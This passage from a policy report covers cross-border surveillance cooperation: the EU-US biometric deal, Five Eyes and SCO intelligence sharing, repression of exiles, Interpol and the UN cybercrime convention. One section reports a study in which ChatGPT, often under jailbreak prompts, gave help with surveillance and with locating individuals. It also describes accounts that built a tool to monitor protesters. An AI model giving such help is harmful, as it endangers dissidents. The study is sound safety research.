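DHS would need the source country's consent before passing data to a third country. Within the United States, federal agencies could share the data with state and local authorities, which the agreement does not bind. If a local force mishandles the data, the main remedy is for federal agencies to stop sharing data with that force.

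The draft sets no maximum period for keeping the data, and DHS could store it for up to 75 years. Under the Commission's September proposal, each side would have to review its retention periods at least once a year, but would not have to reconsider whether to keep a particular person's record.

The April draft falls short of two of the supervisor's requests. He wanted a specific justification for every query, but the draft says only that authorities "may" use logs that record a justification. He also wanted people to have access to American courts regardless of citizenship. The draft provides for "effective" remedies but leaves them to each side's law, and its preamble says that not every type of remedy must be available in every case. Europeans can sue in American courts over data exchanged for law enforcement because Congress passed a statute allowing it. Propp thinks that extending this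 right to border data would probably require another statute, and that Congress would be hard to persuade.

Neither side can take a dispute with the other to a court or tribunal. Either can suspend the agreement over a serious breach, but only after consultations and twenty days' notice. If the EU stopped answering queries because DHS had misused the data, it would put its citizens' visa-free travel at risk, so the American threat would continue to weaken Europe's position after it had signed.

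### What European governments gain and what they concede

Suppose that access to American records is worth r to a European government, that opening its own records costs it c, and that losing visa-free travel would cost it V. Without the threat, the government signs if

r > c

With the threat, it signs if

r + V > c

A signature shows only that the second condition holds. If r is larger than c, the two governments share an interest and the threat is unnecessary. If c is between r and r + V, the government signs only because of the threat.

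European governments seem to want at least some of the exchange. The draft refers to the EU's aim of sharing more information with "strategic partners" for policing and border management. Propp sees a desire for tighter borders on both sides and notes that the EU is introducing its own systems to track foreign visitors. When member governments commented on the proposal in 2025, they did not object to American searches for security threats, according to Statewatch's *US searching for “security threats” in European data*.

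Statewatch's *US access to EU citizens’ biometric data* reports that the Council's presidency even kept open the possibility of sharing data from EU-wide databases. No outside country can currently search those databases directly. A government signing only under threat would have little reason to suggest sharing more data later.

The size of the security benefit is harder to judge. Fingerprints can expose a person who has changed their name, and a foreign conviction for violence may be a good reason to refuse entry. But the 2009 agreements already cover serious crime, so the new one adds value only if it catches people those agreements would miss. Statewatch's *USA border plan requires continuous and systematic transfers of biometric data* reports that in 2023 the Commission was working on a "proof of concept" to assess that added value. Neither the Council's published decision nor the April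 draft says how many impostors or terrorists such searches have caught.

Under the draft, a joint committee would receive statistics on the number of queries, the percentage that produce matches and the speed of replies. A high percentage of matches might mean that the system was finding dangerous people, or that DHS was searching a civil register that contains nearly everyone. To assess the benefit, the committee would also need to know how many matches were false and how many correct ones changed a decision.

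The evidence of pressure is more direct, since the Council's decision begins with the American requirement rather than a European security problem. Biometric Update's *EU weighs biometric data access deal with US as price of visa-free travel* describes governments calculating that their citizens could lose visa-free travel if they resisted. The talks went ahead despite continuing divisions within the EU, according to Biometric Update's *EU divisions persist over US border biometric data framework*.

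The June revision changed little. Besides the stricter test for risk and the annual review, it allowed photographs to be sent only when necessary. American negotiators "strongly" insisted that there be no further limits, according to the draft's notes, as quoted in Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026).

European governments therefore probably accept the principle of exchanging data because they share an interest in it, while pressure explains the timing and many of the terms. They might well have agreed to something like Prüm II without a threat, but they would have been much less likely to offer automatic replies with photographs or a 75-year retention period.

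Bargaining together has helped EU member states, since the framework would give every country it covers the same minimum protections. It does not cover Denmark, and it would apply to Ireland only if the EU notified the United States. Joint bargaining works only if no government makes its own deal, and the Council's presidency called it critically important that members not negotiate separately with Washington during the talks. But according to the draft, "certain" member states already have partnerships with the United States. The draft would require the United States to work with those countries to bring the earlier deals into line with the framework.

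The European Parliament must approve or reject a finished agreement, and a member who votes against it can be blamed if visa-free travel ends. This matches Moravcsik's account of international negotiations. In January, members from the liberal Renew group told the Commission that they considered starting or continuing the talks undesirable. The Parliament could not stop the talks, and the governments have not published their detailed negotiating instructions.

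### A UN duty to collect and a European scheme to share

The EU and the United States can also cite an international obligation. The draft's preamble refers to UN Security Council resolution 2396, adopted in 2017, which requires states to develop systems for collecting biometric data to identify terrorists. The resolution only encourages states to share the data, and it requires collection to comply with domestic law and international human rights law.

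The duty to collect makes sharing easier, because a state that has already paid for a database can exchange records at little extra cost. The duty also applies to governments with very different ideas of terrorism. China, Russia and the United States all had the power to veto the resolution, but none did. All three wanted to find people who had fought for groups such as Islamic State, but a government that treats peaceful separatists as terrorists can cite the same duty when it takes their fingerprints.

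Prüm II, which the EU adopted in March 2024, extends an older police network for exchanging fingerprints and DNA to facial images. It also provides for a central router to replace direct links between national databases. Connecting 27 countries in pairs would take 351 links, whereas with a router each country needs only one. The router was not yet in operation in July 2026.

A detective with a picture of an unknown burglar can use linked biometric databases to search several countries' records. This is useful in a region where criminals can cross most borders without a passport check. It also makes false matches more likely, because a search across ten databases of 5 million faces has the error rate of a search of one database of 50 million.

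Prüm II deals with this partly by allowing more time. Officials have 48 hours for the step that follows a confirmed match, according to Biometric Update's *Next stop for EU’s police biometric data-sharing rules*, and the country that holds the record can review a request for more information and possibly refuse it. The partnership with the United States automates much of what Prüm II leaves to people because a border officer with a queue wants an answer in seconds, while a burglary investigation can usually wait two days.

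EU law generally prohibits giving outside countries information from the EU's central migration and criminal records systems. Lund and Berthélémy warn that the United States could still obtain this information from a national database if a member state copies it there. The supervisor had asked negotiators to rule out such indirect transfers, but under the April draft each national agreement determines which databases can be searched.

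## Intelligence alliances and help in pursuing people abroad

Intelligence agencies often share surveillance material under agreements that stay secret for decades, unlike the biometric agreement with the United States, which the European Parliament can read before it votes. Their best-known alliance is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of UKUSA, an agreement that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946, and the NSA confirms that the five countries still work together. The latest public version of the agreement dated from the mid-1950s until a lawsuit led to new disclosures beginning in December 2017.

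### Raw data, finished reports and originator control

One agency can send another a finished report with an analyst's conclusions, or the raw data behind it, such as intercepted phone calls. The receiving agency can use raw data to pursue questions the report's author didn't ask, including about people who never interested the sender. The Five Eyes share both. Lawfare's *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* reports that, under the 1950s text of the alliance's agreement, members by default share all the signals intelligence they gather, along with their techniques. Under an appendix, they are to exchange it "continuously, currently and without request". Because AI lets each analyst get through more material, it can make a partner's raw data more valuable even if the partner collects nothing new.

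Originator control, also called the third-party rule, limits what the recipient can do with shared material. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency explains in *Surveillance by intelligence services* that a service may not pass on material it receives from abroad or use it for any purpose other than the agreed one. Only the originating service can lift these limits. The rule protects sources. If a phone call is read out in court, for example, the people who were on it learn that it was intercepted. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case at the European Court of Human Rights, one government argued that states might refuse to share intelligence at all without such a guarantee.

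The difficulty with the third-party rule is whether courts and parliamentary committees count as third parties. Suppose Danish intelligence sends German intelligence a tip, and the Germans put a man under surveillance because of it. If a German committee asks to see the tip, the German service can reply that only Denmark may release it. The committee can't summon Danish officials, and Denmark's parliament has little reason to ask about a man in Germany. The Fundamental Rights Agency found that services use the rule to withhold information about international cooperation from oversight bodies. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*, which examines a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain, also calls the rule an obstacle to oversight.

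Some EU countries have stopped treating oversight bodies as third parties and now give them full access to material from abroad. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* predicts that this will improve cooperation, because partners can trust information from a well-supervised service more. Partners with something to hide may not react this way. But services whose overseers have full access still exchange intelligence, so originator control doesn't have to exclude parliaments.

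### Getting from a partner what the law forbids

Campaigners object that an intelligence service can obtain from a partner what its own country's law forbids it to collect. A coalition that intervened in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* asked the court to prevent this and to allow sharing only with sufficient safeguards and a sound legal basis for the original interception.

The British government cited oversight by a tribunal and an interception commissioner. In a separate opinion in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a judge called their supervision of material from abroad "practically inoperative". The tribunal acted only on complaints, and people rarely complain about surveillance they don't know about. The commissioner could do no more than report serious errors to the prime minister.

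The judge also objected that the court had required independent control when a state sends bulk material abroad, but not when it receives it. In the judge's example, one Londoner sends another a message through a server, and a partner service copies it abroad. British officers could then receive the message with weaker safeguards than if they had intercepted it themselves. Banning them from asking partners to evade the law would not solve this, because the Five Eyes exchange material without anyone having to ask.

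The public evidence shows how services could get round domestic law, but not how often they do it. The 1950s documents establish that sharing was the default, and Edward Snowden described how Denmark's and Germany's promises to protect their own citizens could cancel each other out. A British case about bulk data revealed that the watchdogs had looked into whether the agencies were sharing such data abroad. Computer Weekly's *Oversight of intelligence agencies data sharing has failed, court hears* reports that the documents did not reveal whether the watchdogs had ever audited the sharing.

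### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's common lists

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) has ten members: Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Their security services cooperate through its Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure (RATS) in Tashkent. RATS keeps shared lists of people and groups, unlike UKUSA, which pools intercepted communications. The SCO agreement founding RATS provides for a database of terrorist, separatist and extremist organisations and of the individuals and non-governmental organisations that support them. By 2019 the RATS register of wanted people had more than 6,600 names, according to Kun.uz's *RATS SCO searches for more than 6,600 people suspected of extremism* (2019). Separate lists covered more than 4,500 foreign fighters and over 115 banned organisations.

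When governments share lists of names rather than raw data, police in one country can act on another's accusation without seeing the evidence for it, so the definition of an extremist matters a great deal. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization's (2017) convention on extremism defines it as ideology and practices aimed at resolving conflicts "through violent and other unconstitutional actions". Because of the word "other", the definition also covers people who use no violence. Extremist acts include instigating political or religious discord, and each member state defines the offences in its own law. A government can therefore ban a peaceful association as extremist and then ask its neighbours for help against the association's members.

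The convention makes these offences extraditable. A member state can send officers to attend searches and investigations in another member's territory if the host agrees, and the host has five days to decide. The requesting state can insist on confidentiality. Members must also prevent people "involved in" such offences from getting refugee status. The text does not require a conviction first, so exiles can be denied this protection without having been found guilty of anything.

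SCO members can refuse a request that would harm their sovereignty or security or break their own law, and where a country's extradition rules require it, the act must be a crime in both states. But an exile would struggle to challenge an entry in the database, because the archives of RATS are immune from search and seizure in every member state. The SCO has granted this secrecy to the joint body by treaty, whereas in the Five Eyes secrecy depends on the service that supplied the material.

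The members face real terrorist threats, notably from the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Ruslan Mirzayev, then the director of RATS, said that one year of information exchange had led to 447 detentions and 54 convictions (The Astana Times' *SCO RATS Committee Director Highlights Achievements in Security Collaboration, Cooperation Program*). He also said that the authorities had prevented 69 attacks and blocked 24,536 online resources. Because the definitions are so broad, these totals could include peaceful preachers as well as bomb-makers.

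Even India and Pakistan, bitter rivals, cooperate in RATS. At a 2026 meeting chaired by Pakistan, members agreed that India would host a seminar on extremists' use of the internet. They also plan a joint "information operation" to discredit groups that aim to undermine members' constitutional order, according to UzA's *Tashkent hosts the 45th meeting of the SCO RATS Council*.

### AI in the two alliances

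The clearest examples of AI use come from individual agencies. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) cites earlier research on SKYNET, an NSA programme used in Afghanistan and Pakistan that analysed communications records from 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reports that Russia's security service, the FSB, planned an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with closed databases, but the contractor never delivered it. Neither example shows AI running on an alliance's pooled data. The public UKUSA texts are decades too old to show whether the Five Eyes use AI in this way.

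RATS officials have talked about AI mainly as a tool of terrorists. But at a UN event in July 2026, UN staff described an early-warning network for Central Asia to which RATS contributes. The UN staff plan to use AI to help find early signs of radicalisation and extremist narratives online, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Cooperation between the UN, the SCO RATS and the CIS ATC*. They want governments to respond in ways that respect human rights, which will be hard if those governments treat peaceful opposition as extremism.

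In September 2026 the SCO's leaders approved regulations for a Universal Centre to counter a wider range of security threats (Fergana News' *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit*). They are building it on RATS. They also signed a memorandum on AI and agreed on a plan for regional data centres. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026) describes these measures without mentioning a shared surveillance system.

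### Detaining and returning exiles for another government

A government that uses intelligence to locate an exile still needs someone to make the arrest. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan of Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014 (*Collaboration and Resistance*, 2026). According to Freedom House, at least 54 governments have tried to silence critics abroad, and the incidents took place in 107 countries. China was the leading perpetrator in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia (The Jakarta Post, *Transnational repression worsened last year*, 2026).

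Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan do not report what share of incidents depended on the host state, but their categories allow an estimate. They counted 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations, which normally require the host's own officials. If no incident appears in both categories, that makes 97 of 126 incidents, or 77%. Some of these may not have been knowing favours to another government, since officials can also act on a misleading warrant or for reasons of their own. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China, and if each man counts as an incident, that one decision accounts for 40 of the 48 deportations.

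The database covers only direct, physical incidents, not online threats. Freedom House usually excludes immigration detention that doesn't end in deportation, unless there is evidence that a foreign government asked for it. It also left out people deported from the United States whose fate it could not establish, so the true number of incidents is probably higher.

Other countries had offered to take the Uyghurs, but Thailand's deputy foreign minister said that returning them helped avoid "retaliation from China". Thailand also let Vietnamese police into its immigration detention centres to press members of ethnic minorities to go home.

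Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan conclude that the security services of three East African countries, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, increasingly coordinate to silence dissent. Kenya at first denied helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024, then admitted it and cited the national interest and trade. In January 2025 armed men in Nairobi abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, and tried to get into her phone. Her movement blames Tanzanian agents. In July 2025 a Kenyan protester briefly disappeared in Tanzania after criticising Kenya's security forces.

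Such favours can sustain themselves in a way that human rights treaties can't. Suppose two governments each return one exile a year to the other. A return is worth b to the government that receives the exile and costs c to the one that helps, perhaps in protests or sanctions. A government that keeps helping gains b − c every year. One that accepts a return but refuses to give one gains b once, and then the exchange ends. With δ again measuring how much a government values next year's payoff, helping is worthwhile if

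(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b

which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b

If a government gains three times as much from receiving help as it loses by giving it, it will keep helping even if it values next year only a third as much as this year. Outside penalties can end the arrangement by increasing what a government loses when it helps. The United States took this approach in 2025, when it restricted visas for Thai officials responsible for returning Uyghurs to China.

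Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find that democracies rarely if ever directly help foreign security services pursue exiles, but their immigration systems can have the same result. The United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, whom Russia promptly arrested. It also sent dozens of asylum seekers back to Iran. According to a legal defence group, ICE first let Iranian consular staff visit detainees to persuade them to return. Consular visits usually protect citizens detained abroad, but these detainees had fled the government that sent the visitors. American officials may have wanted only to increase deportations, but in doing so they helped Iran get people back.

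### Interpol notices

A government without a willing partner can try Interpol, which passes police information among 196 member countries. Interpol can't arrest anyone, but it publishes Red Notices, which ask police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person, and carries less formal requests called diffusions. Its constitution forbids political cases. Even so, Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 of the known 2025 incidents, about 9%, to Interpol.

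A task force of 45 people reviews incoming requests, which include an average of more than 10,000 Red Notices a year. That is over 220 per person, or about one every working day, not counting diffusions. Interpol's rules generally presume that a member's request is valid.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Interpol added checks on Russian requests but still approved 90% of them, according to leaked documents. About half of the people who complained got their notices removed. This shows that the first review let many bad notices through, but it doesn't mean that half of all Russian notices were abusive, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain.

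Appeals against Interpol Red Notices can take a long time to succeed. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards detained her on the same notice in September 2025. Interpol invalidated it only in early 2026.

The host country can protect an exile more quickly. Kenya detained the Sudanese politician Yassir Arman on a Red Notice in March 2025 and released him a day later, after recognising that the case was political. But Kenya had helped Uganda seize Besigye a few months earlier, so an exile's safety there seems to depend partly on which government makes the request.

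### Monitoring exiles with language models

Governments can use language models to find critics abroad before asking anyone to detain them. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned. The users worked on sales material and code for a tool to monitor posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. One stated purpose of the tool was to find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

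The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify the descriptions of the tool or whether anyone had used it. The code mostly relied on one of Meta's Llama models, which users can run on their own computers, so banning the accounts would not have stopped the tool from working. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* later described other banned accounts that sought help with large-scale monitoring. The company thought their activity looked like the work of individuals rather than institutions and called its evidence a "limited snapshot".

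In an October 2026 study, Hussain tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance, using 110 requests in seven categories, including infrastructure, computer code and the targeting of individuals. Half were plain requests and half were "jailbreaks", worded to get round the model's safeguards. Hussain entered all of them between March and May 2026 through the free public website, each in a new session without logging in, and judged every answer by hand.

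| Requests | Number | Answered with substantive guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55 | 33 (60%) |
| Jailbreak | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| All | 110 | 73 (66%) |

When Hussain retried the 22 failed plain requests with a jailbreak prefix, 8 more succeeded. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 12 of the 17 requests that involved profiling and locating individuals, the category closest to the pursuit of exiles. In three cases, ChatGPT declined a jailbreak request but still supplied code for a narrower version of it.

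These percentages describe the 110 requests, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain developed the requests by trial and error and built the jailbreaks from techniques that had worked in a pilot. The plain and jailbreak requests also described different tasks, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure the effect of jailbreaking. One person judged the answers, although two language models also judging them agreed with 84.5% to 95.5% of those judgements. The test is hard to repeat because the website didn't disclose which version of the model was answering.

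The study also didn't compare ChatGPT with a search engine. Hussain accepts that much of the guidance is probably available elsewhere, but argues that a chatbot makes it easier to use by combining scattered information and answering follow-up questions. An experienced surveillance engineer would gain little from this, but a security service with few engineers might gain much more, and might then need less help from a foreign supplier to find its exiles.

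## Technical standards and treaties

Governments use treaties to give police a legal basis for requesting data from foreign servers, such as an exile's emails, and technical standards to make cameras from different manufacturers work with the same software. Companies and campaigners take part in some of the negotiations, but Natorski finds that governments still decide what goes on the agenda in AI diplomacy, what the parties agree and how they carry it out.

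### How the International Telecommunication Union makes standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has 193 member states and calls its standards "recommendations". Governments and member companies send written proposals to committees of specialists called study groups. If a group takes up a proposal, an editor collects comments and produces a series of drafts. Once the group thinks a purely technical text is ready, members have a few weeks to comment, and the ITU adopts it if nobody raises a serious objection. A text with consequences for policy or regulation goes through a slower procedure in which only governments decide.

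A company that attends every meeting and regularly proposes text has a large advantage over a government that sends one delegate or none. Civil society is barely represented. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, found "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts" at ITU standards meetings, according to Hi-Network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023).

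ITU standards are voluntary until a government writes them into a law or a contract. South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* reports that developing countries adopt them as policy more often than other countries do. Writing a standard for video surveillance takes engineers and time, and a ministry short of both can cite the ITU's version when it invites bids. A company whose cameras don't comply then can't win the contract.

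### Chinese proposals on face recognition

In late 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* cited leaked documents showing that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Human rights campaigners objected that the drafts read more like policy recommendations than technical specifications, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019). If they were right, the drafts belonged in the slower procedure, where governments would have decided whether to approve them, though many of those governments were potential customers.

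Chinese companies drafting biometric surveillance standards for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) faced fairly little competition from Western companies. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* explains that European and North American firms put their effort into other standards bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force.

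The proposals also have a commercial explanation. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), the standards would let different companies' surveillance equipment work together, and China has long tried to make international standards match the way its products already work. Compatibility also helps buyers change suppliers. A city with standard video formats could keep its cameras and replace only the software, whereas Ecuador can't easily replace the closed software in ECU 911. But standard formats also make it easier for police to follow people by combining footage from separate networks, including networks in different countries.

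The sales advantage may be modest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competitor has to spend $5 million redesigning its product to comply. If it expects 50 sales, the redesign adds $100,000 to the cost of each, less than 0.5% of a $22 million contract (about the median in Beraja and colleagues' data). If it expects only two sales, the redesign adds $2.5 million to the cost of each, or about 11%. Such a standard would hinder small or occasional sellers more than a large rival.

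There is little evidence that these standards affect purchases. The 2019 reports concerned proposals, which ITU members can amend or drop, and an adopted standard matters only if buyers ask for it. Showing an effect would require finding contracts that cited the standard and bidders that lost because of it. The 2019 drafts also can't explain much of China's lead in surveillance exports, since Beraja and colleagues measured that lead in deals from 2008 to 2021.

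### What the UN cybercrime convention requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Russia had started the process with a General Assembly resolution in 2019, but negotiators copied the core of the text from the Budapest Convention, according to an analysis in Just Security. That convention is a 2001 treaty of the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. The Council's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the Budapest Convention as of 2 June 2026. Russia, China and India have not joined it.

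The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, as reproduced by the Council of the European Union (2025), defines eleven crimes. Six concern computers and data: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, misuse of hacking tools, and forgery. The others are online theft or fraud, child sexual abuse material, grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The convention's duties extend well beyond these crimes.

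| Type of crime | What parties must do |
|---|---|
| The convention's eleven crimes | Punish them at home, treat them as extraditable and help one another investigate them |
| Any "serious crime", with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Help one another collect and share electronic evidence |
| Any crime at all | Give their own authorities powers to collect electronic evidence |

A government can bring an offence into the second row by raising its maximum sentence to four years. Russia failed to get "extremism" into the list of crimes, but it can still ask another country for electronic evidence of extremism if Russian law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for the offence, though the other country can refuse.

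Each party to the convention must let its authorities order a company to preserve data for a renewable period of up to 90 days and to hand data over. The authorities must also be able to search a computer, follow the data to connected systems within the country, and require anyone who understands a system to give them reasonable information for the search. The Global Network Initiative warns in its *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025) that the convention could lead to harassment of technology companies' staff.

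The convention requires countries to let authorities record traffic data in real time, such as who contacted whom and when, and intercept the content of messages for serious crimes that each country selects. Companies must keep both kinds of monitoring secret. They need only help within their existing technical capability, so they don't have to redesign a service to make it easier to tap. Parties to the Budapest Convention already have similar duties, so the new ones fall mainly on other countries. Some of those countries will need interception equipment and training, and the new convention's preamble encourages technical assistance and the transfer of technology. The new convention could therefore enlarge the market for companies such as those that supplied Pakistan.

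It also does little to restrict governments' own hacking. Access and interception are crimes only when they are "without right", so police who break into a phone with authority under their own law commit neither crime in their own country.

### A request for an exile's emails

Suppose a country punishes insults to its president with up to five years in prison. An exiled critic keeps her email with a company in another country, and both countries have ratified the convention.

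The government first asks the host country to preserve her messages, and can ask it not to tell her. Insulting the president does not have to be a crime in the host country at this stage, although some countries can reserve the right to refuse if they expect to reject the later request for disclosure. The host must keep the data for at least 60 days.

The government then asks for the messages themselves. The host country may refuse because the critic has done nothing illegal under its law, or because complying would harm its security or other essential interests. It also has no duty to help if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish her for her political opinions. It must give reasons for refusing, but it can choose to help even if the conduct is legal there.

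Only the host government can use these grounds for refusal, and the critic may not even know about the request. The convention lets the host protect her if it wants to, but it also gives the host a respectable reason to comply if the two governments exchange favours, as Kenya and Uganda appear to have done. A treaty that makes helping look like an ordinary legal duty also makes it less politically damaging, so such exchanges are easier to sustain.

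Parties must also run 24-hour contact points that can help locate suspects. Their authorities may send information without a request if they think it could help another country's criminal investigations.

This arrangement is better for defendants than intelligence sharing in one respect. The receiving country needs the sender's consent to use evidence in a different case, but not to disclose material that helps to clear an accused person. It has to notify the sender and consult if asked, but the sender has no veto like the one intelligence agencies claim under originator control.

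### The dispute over safeguards

Article 6 states that nothing in the convention permits the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms". Article 24 requires each country to subject its investigative powers to safeguards in its own law, consistent with its human rights obligations and the principle of proportionality. These safeguards must include independent review and an effective remedy, but only "as appropriate" and "pursuant to the domestic law" of each country.

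In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), nineteen organisations urged governments not to sign the convention. They point out that many governments impose long sentences for criticism, peaceful protest, same-sex relationships or journalism, all of which could count as serious crimes under the convention. They add that it has no way to suspend a country that systematically violates rights. CIVICUS Lens' *The Cybercrime Convention risks becoming a tool for global surveillance* objects that authorisation by an independent court is optional and that governments may refuse foreign requests but never have to. Freedom House (2025) expects the treaty to make transnational repression easier.

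The EU's governments reached the opposite conclusion when they approved the convention in June 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1347* (2026) calls the safeguards "robust" and treats them as so central to the convention that no country may opt out of them, and it instructs the EU to object if a country outside the EU tries. It also argues that joining quickly will give the EU an early voice in how the convention works. The European Parliament had consented by 497 votes to 91, with 46 abstentions, according to its *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2026).

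The Council's reading of the convention is generous in places. It credits the convention with data protection principles such as data minimisation, the rule that authorities should share no more than they need, but the article on personal data mostly refers each country to its own law and existing international obligations. German and EU law will strongly protect data leaving Germany, while data moving between two countries with weak privacy laws will have much less protection. The receiving country must have "effective and appropriate safeguards", but the article doesn't define them.

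Supporters of the UN Cybercrime Convention argue more convincingly that it could have been worse. Just Security concludes that a coalition of democracies largely determined the outcome, kept out most of Russia's proposals and secured safeguards that set a precedent for later UN treaties on crime. It also expects the convention to help with countries outside the Budapest system. For example, a fraud victim in Ghana may depend on server records in a country that has no other agreement with Ghana. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention* reports that officials from Switzerland and Ghana made a similar case and stressed that the convention adds to regional treaties rather than replacing them.

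Both sides can be right, because the safeguards depend on which country receives the request. The convention probably adds little risk for people whose data is in a country with independent courts and officials willing to refuse, but it adds more if that country wants to please the government making the request.

Governments disagreed about the human rights language, so the negotiations don't show a single common interest. Iran repeatedly asked for votes to delete the sentence against suppressing rights. The deletion failed, with Russia, India, Venezuela and 20 other states supporting it, according to Sizzltek's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

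Some governments were divided internally, as Farrell and Newman's work on transatlantic coalitions would suggest. More than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, including the United States, warned that the treaty "could be misused as a tool for acts of domestic and transnational repression". CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom, Privacy, and Due Process* asks why law enforcement officials from the same governments negotiated it. One plausible explanation is that police investigating fraud or child abuse benefit from faster access to foreign evidence, while a human rights office is accountable for what happens to dissidents.

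### Signatures across political blocs

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 72 parties signed the convention in Hanoi and that 96 had signed by 4 December 2026. The United States had not. By late September, the signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* included nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (all but Pakistan) and three of the Five Eyes countries (Britain, Canada and Australia). North Korea and Iran signed on the same day as France and Poland.

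Signing the convention commits a country to much less than ratifying it does. The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. After the signing ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime predicted that reaching 40 would not take long. More than a year later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified.

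Qatar, the first to ratify, declared that it was not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because they conflicted with Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. It made no such exception for the surveillance powers or the sharing of evidence. Other parties could object that Qatar has rejected too much of the convention, but the database recorded no objections by mid-July. Azerbaijan and Vietnam said they would treat the convention as a legal basis for extradition, though Vietnam would do so only with countries that do the same.

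All three rejected the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, and the EU has decided to reject it for disputes within its own powers. That leaves a periodic review of how parties carry out the convention, which Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes as cooperative, not punitive. The review could still embarrass a government if someone is free to raise a particular case.

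In January 2026, governments failed to agree on how non-governmental groups could take part in meetings of the parties to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and the rules remain unsettled. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that the disputed proposals include restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries. A group that couldn't name a country could hardly show that that country's government had used the convention against an exile.

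### Proposals for more crimes

When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also agreed to negotiate a protocol that could add crimes. This was a compromise with Russia, which wanted the convention to cover many more crimes. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider the protocol.

Russia's proposal covers extremism, public disorder, "historical content" and the criminal use of AI. A general provision covers other intentional, unlawful uses of computers that cause substantial harm. Russia also wants wider powers for electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. China's proposal would criminalise the deliberate use of AI to spread false information, and could make companies liable for providing payment, advertising or technical services to criminals if they should have known about the crime. By making some uses of AI crimes, the protocol could lead to more surveillance,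 since police would have to investigate who wrote a false post and which software they used.

The existing convention can cover many crimes committed with AI because its definitions are technologically neutral. Using a language model to defraud someone, for example, is still fraud. Anjum and Abdalla argue that governments should first identify conduct that current law misses. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have asked for similar restraint. Brazil has raised concerns that technology makes it easier to abuse women and children, and other governments want action on scams. A narrow protocol on such harms might attract support from countries that would never accept Russia's list.

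Russia's position suggests that governments can all want access to evidence across borders even when they disagree about what should be a crime. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the Russian government plans to submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Russia had wanted a treaty against subversion and "discrediting the authorities", but the convention mainly covers hacking and fraud.

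### National-security exemptions in AI law

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, both from 2024, set rules for AI itself. The Act is a law that applies directly in EU member countries, while the Convention is an international treaty. Both have national-security exemptions, but these are worded differently.

| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
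| Connection to national security | The system must serve military, defence or national-security purposes exclusively | The activity need only relate to protecting national-security interests |
| Condition | None in the exemption itself | The activity must comply with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions |
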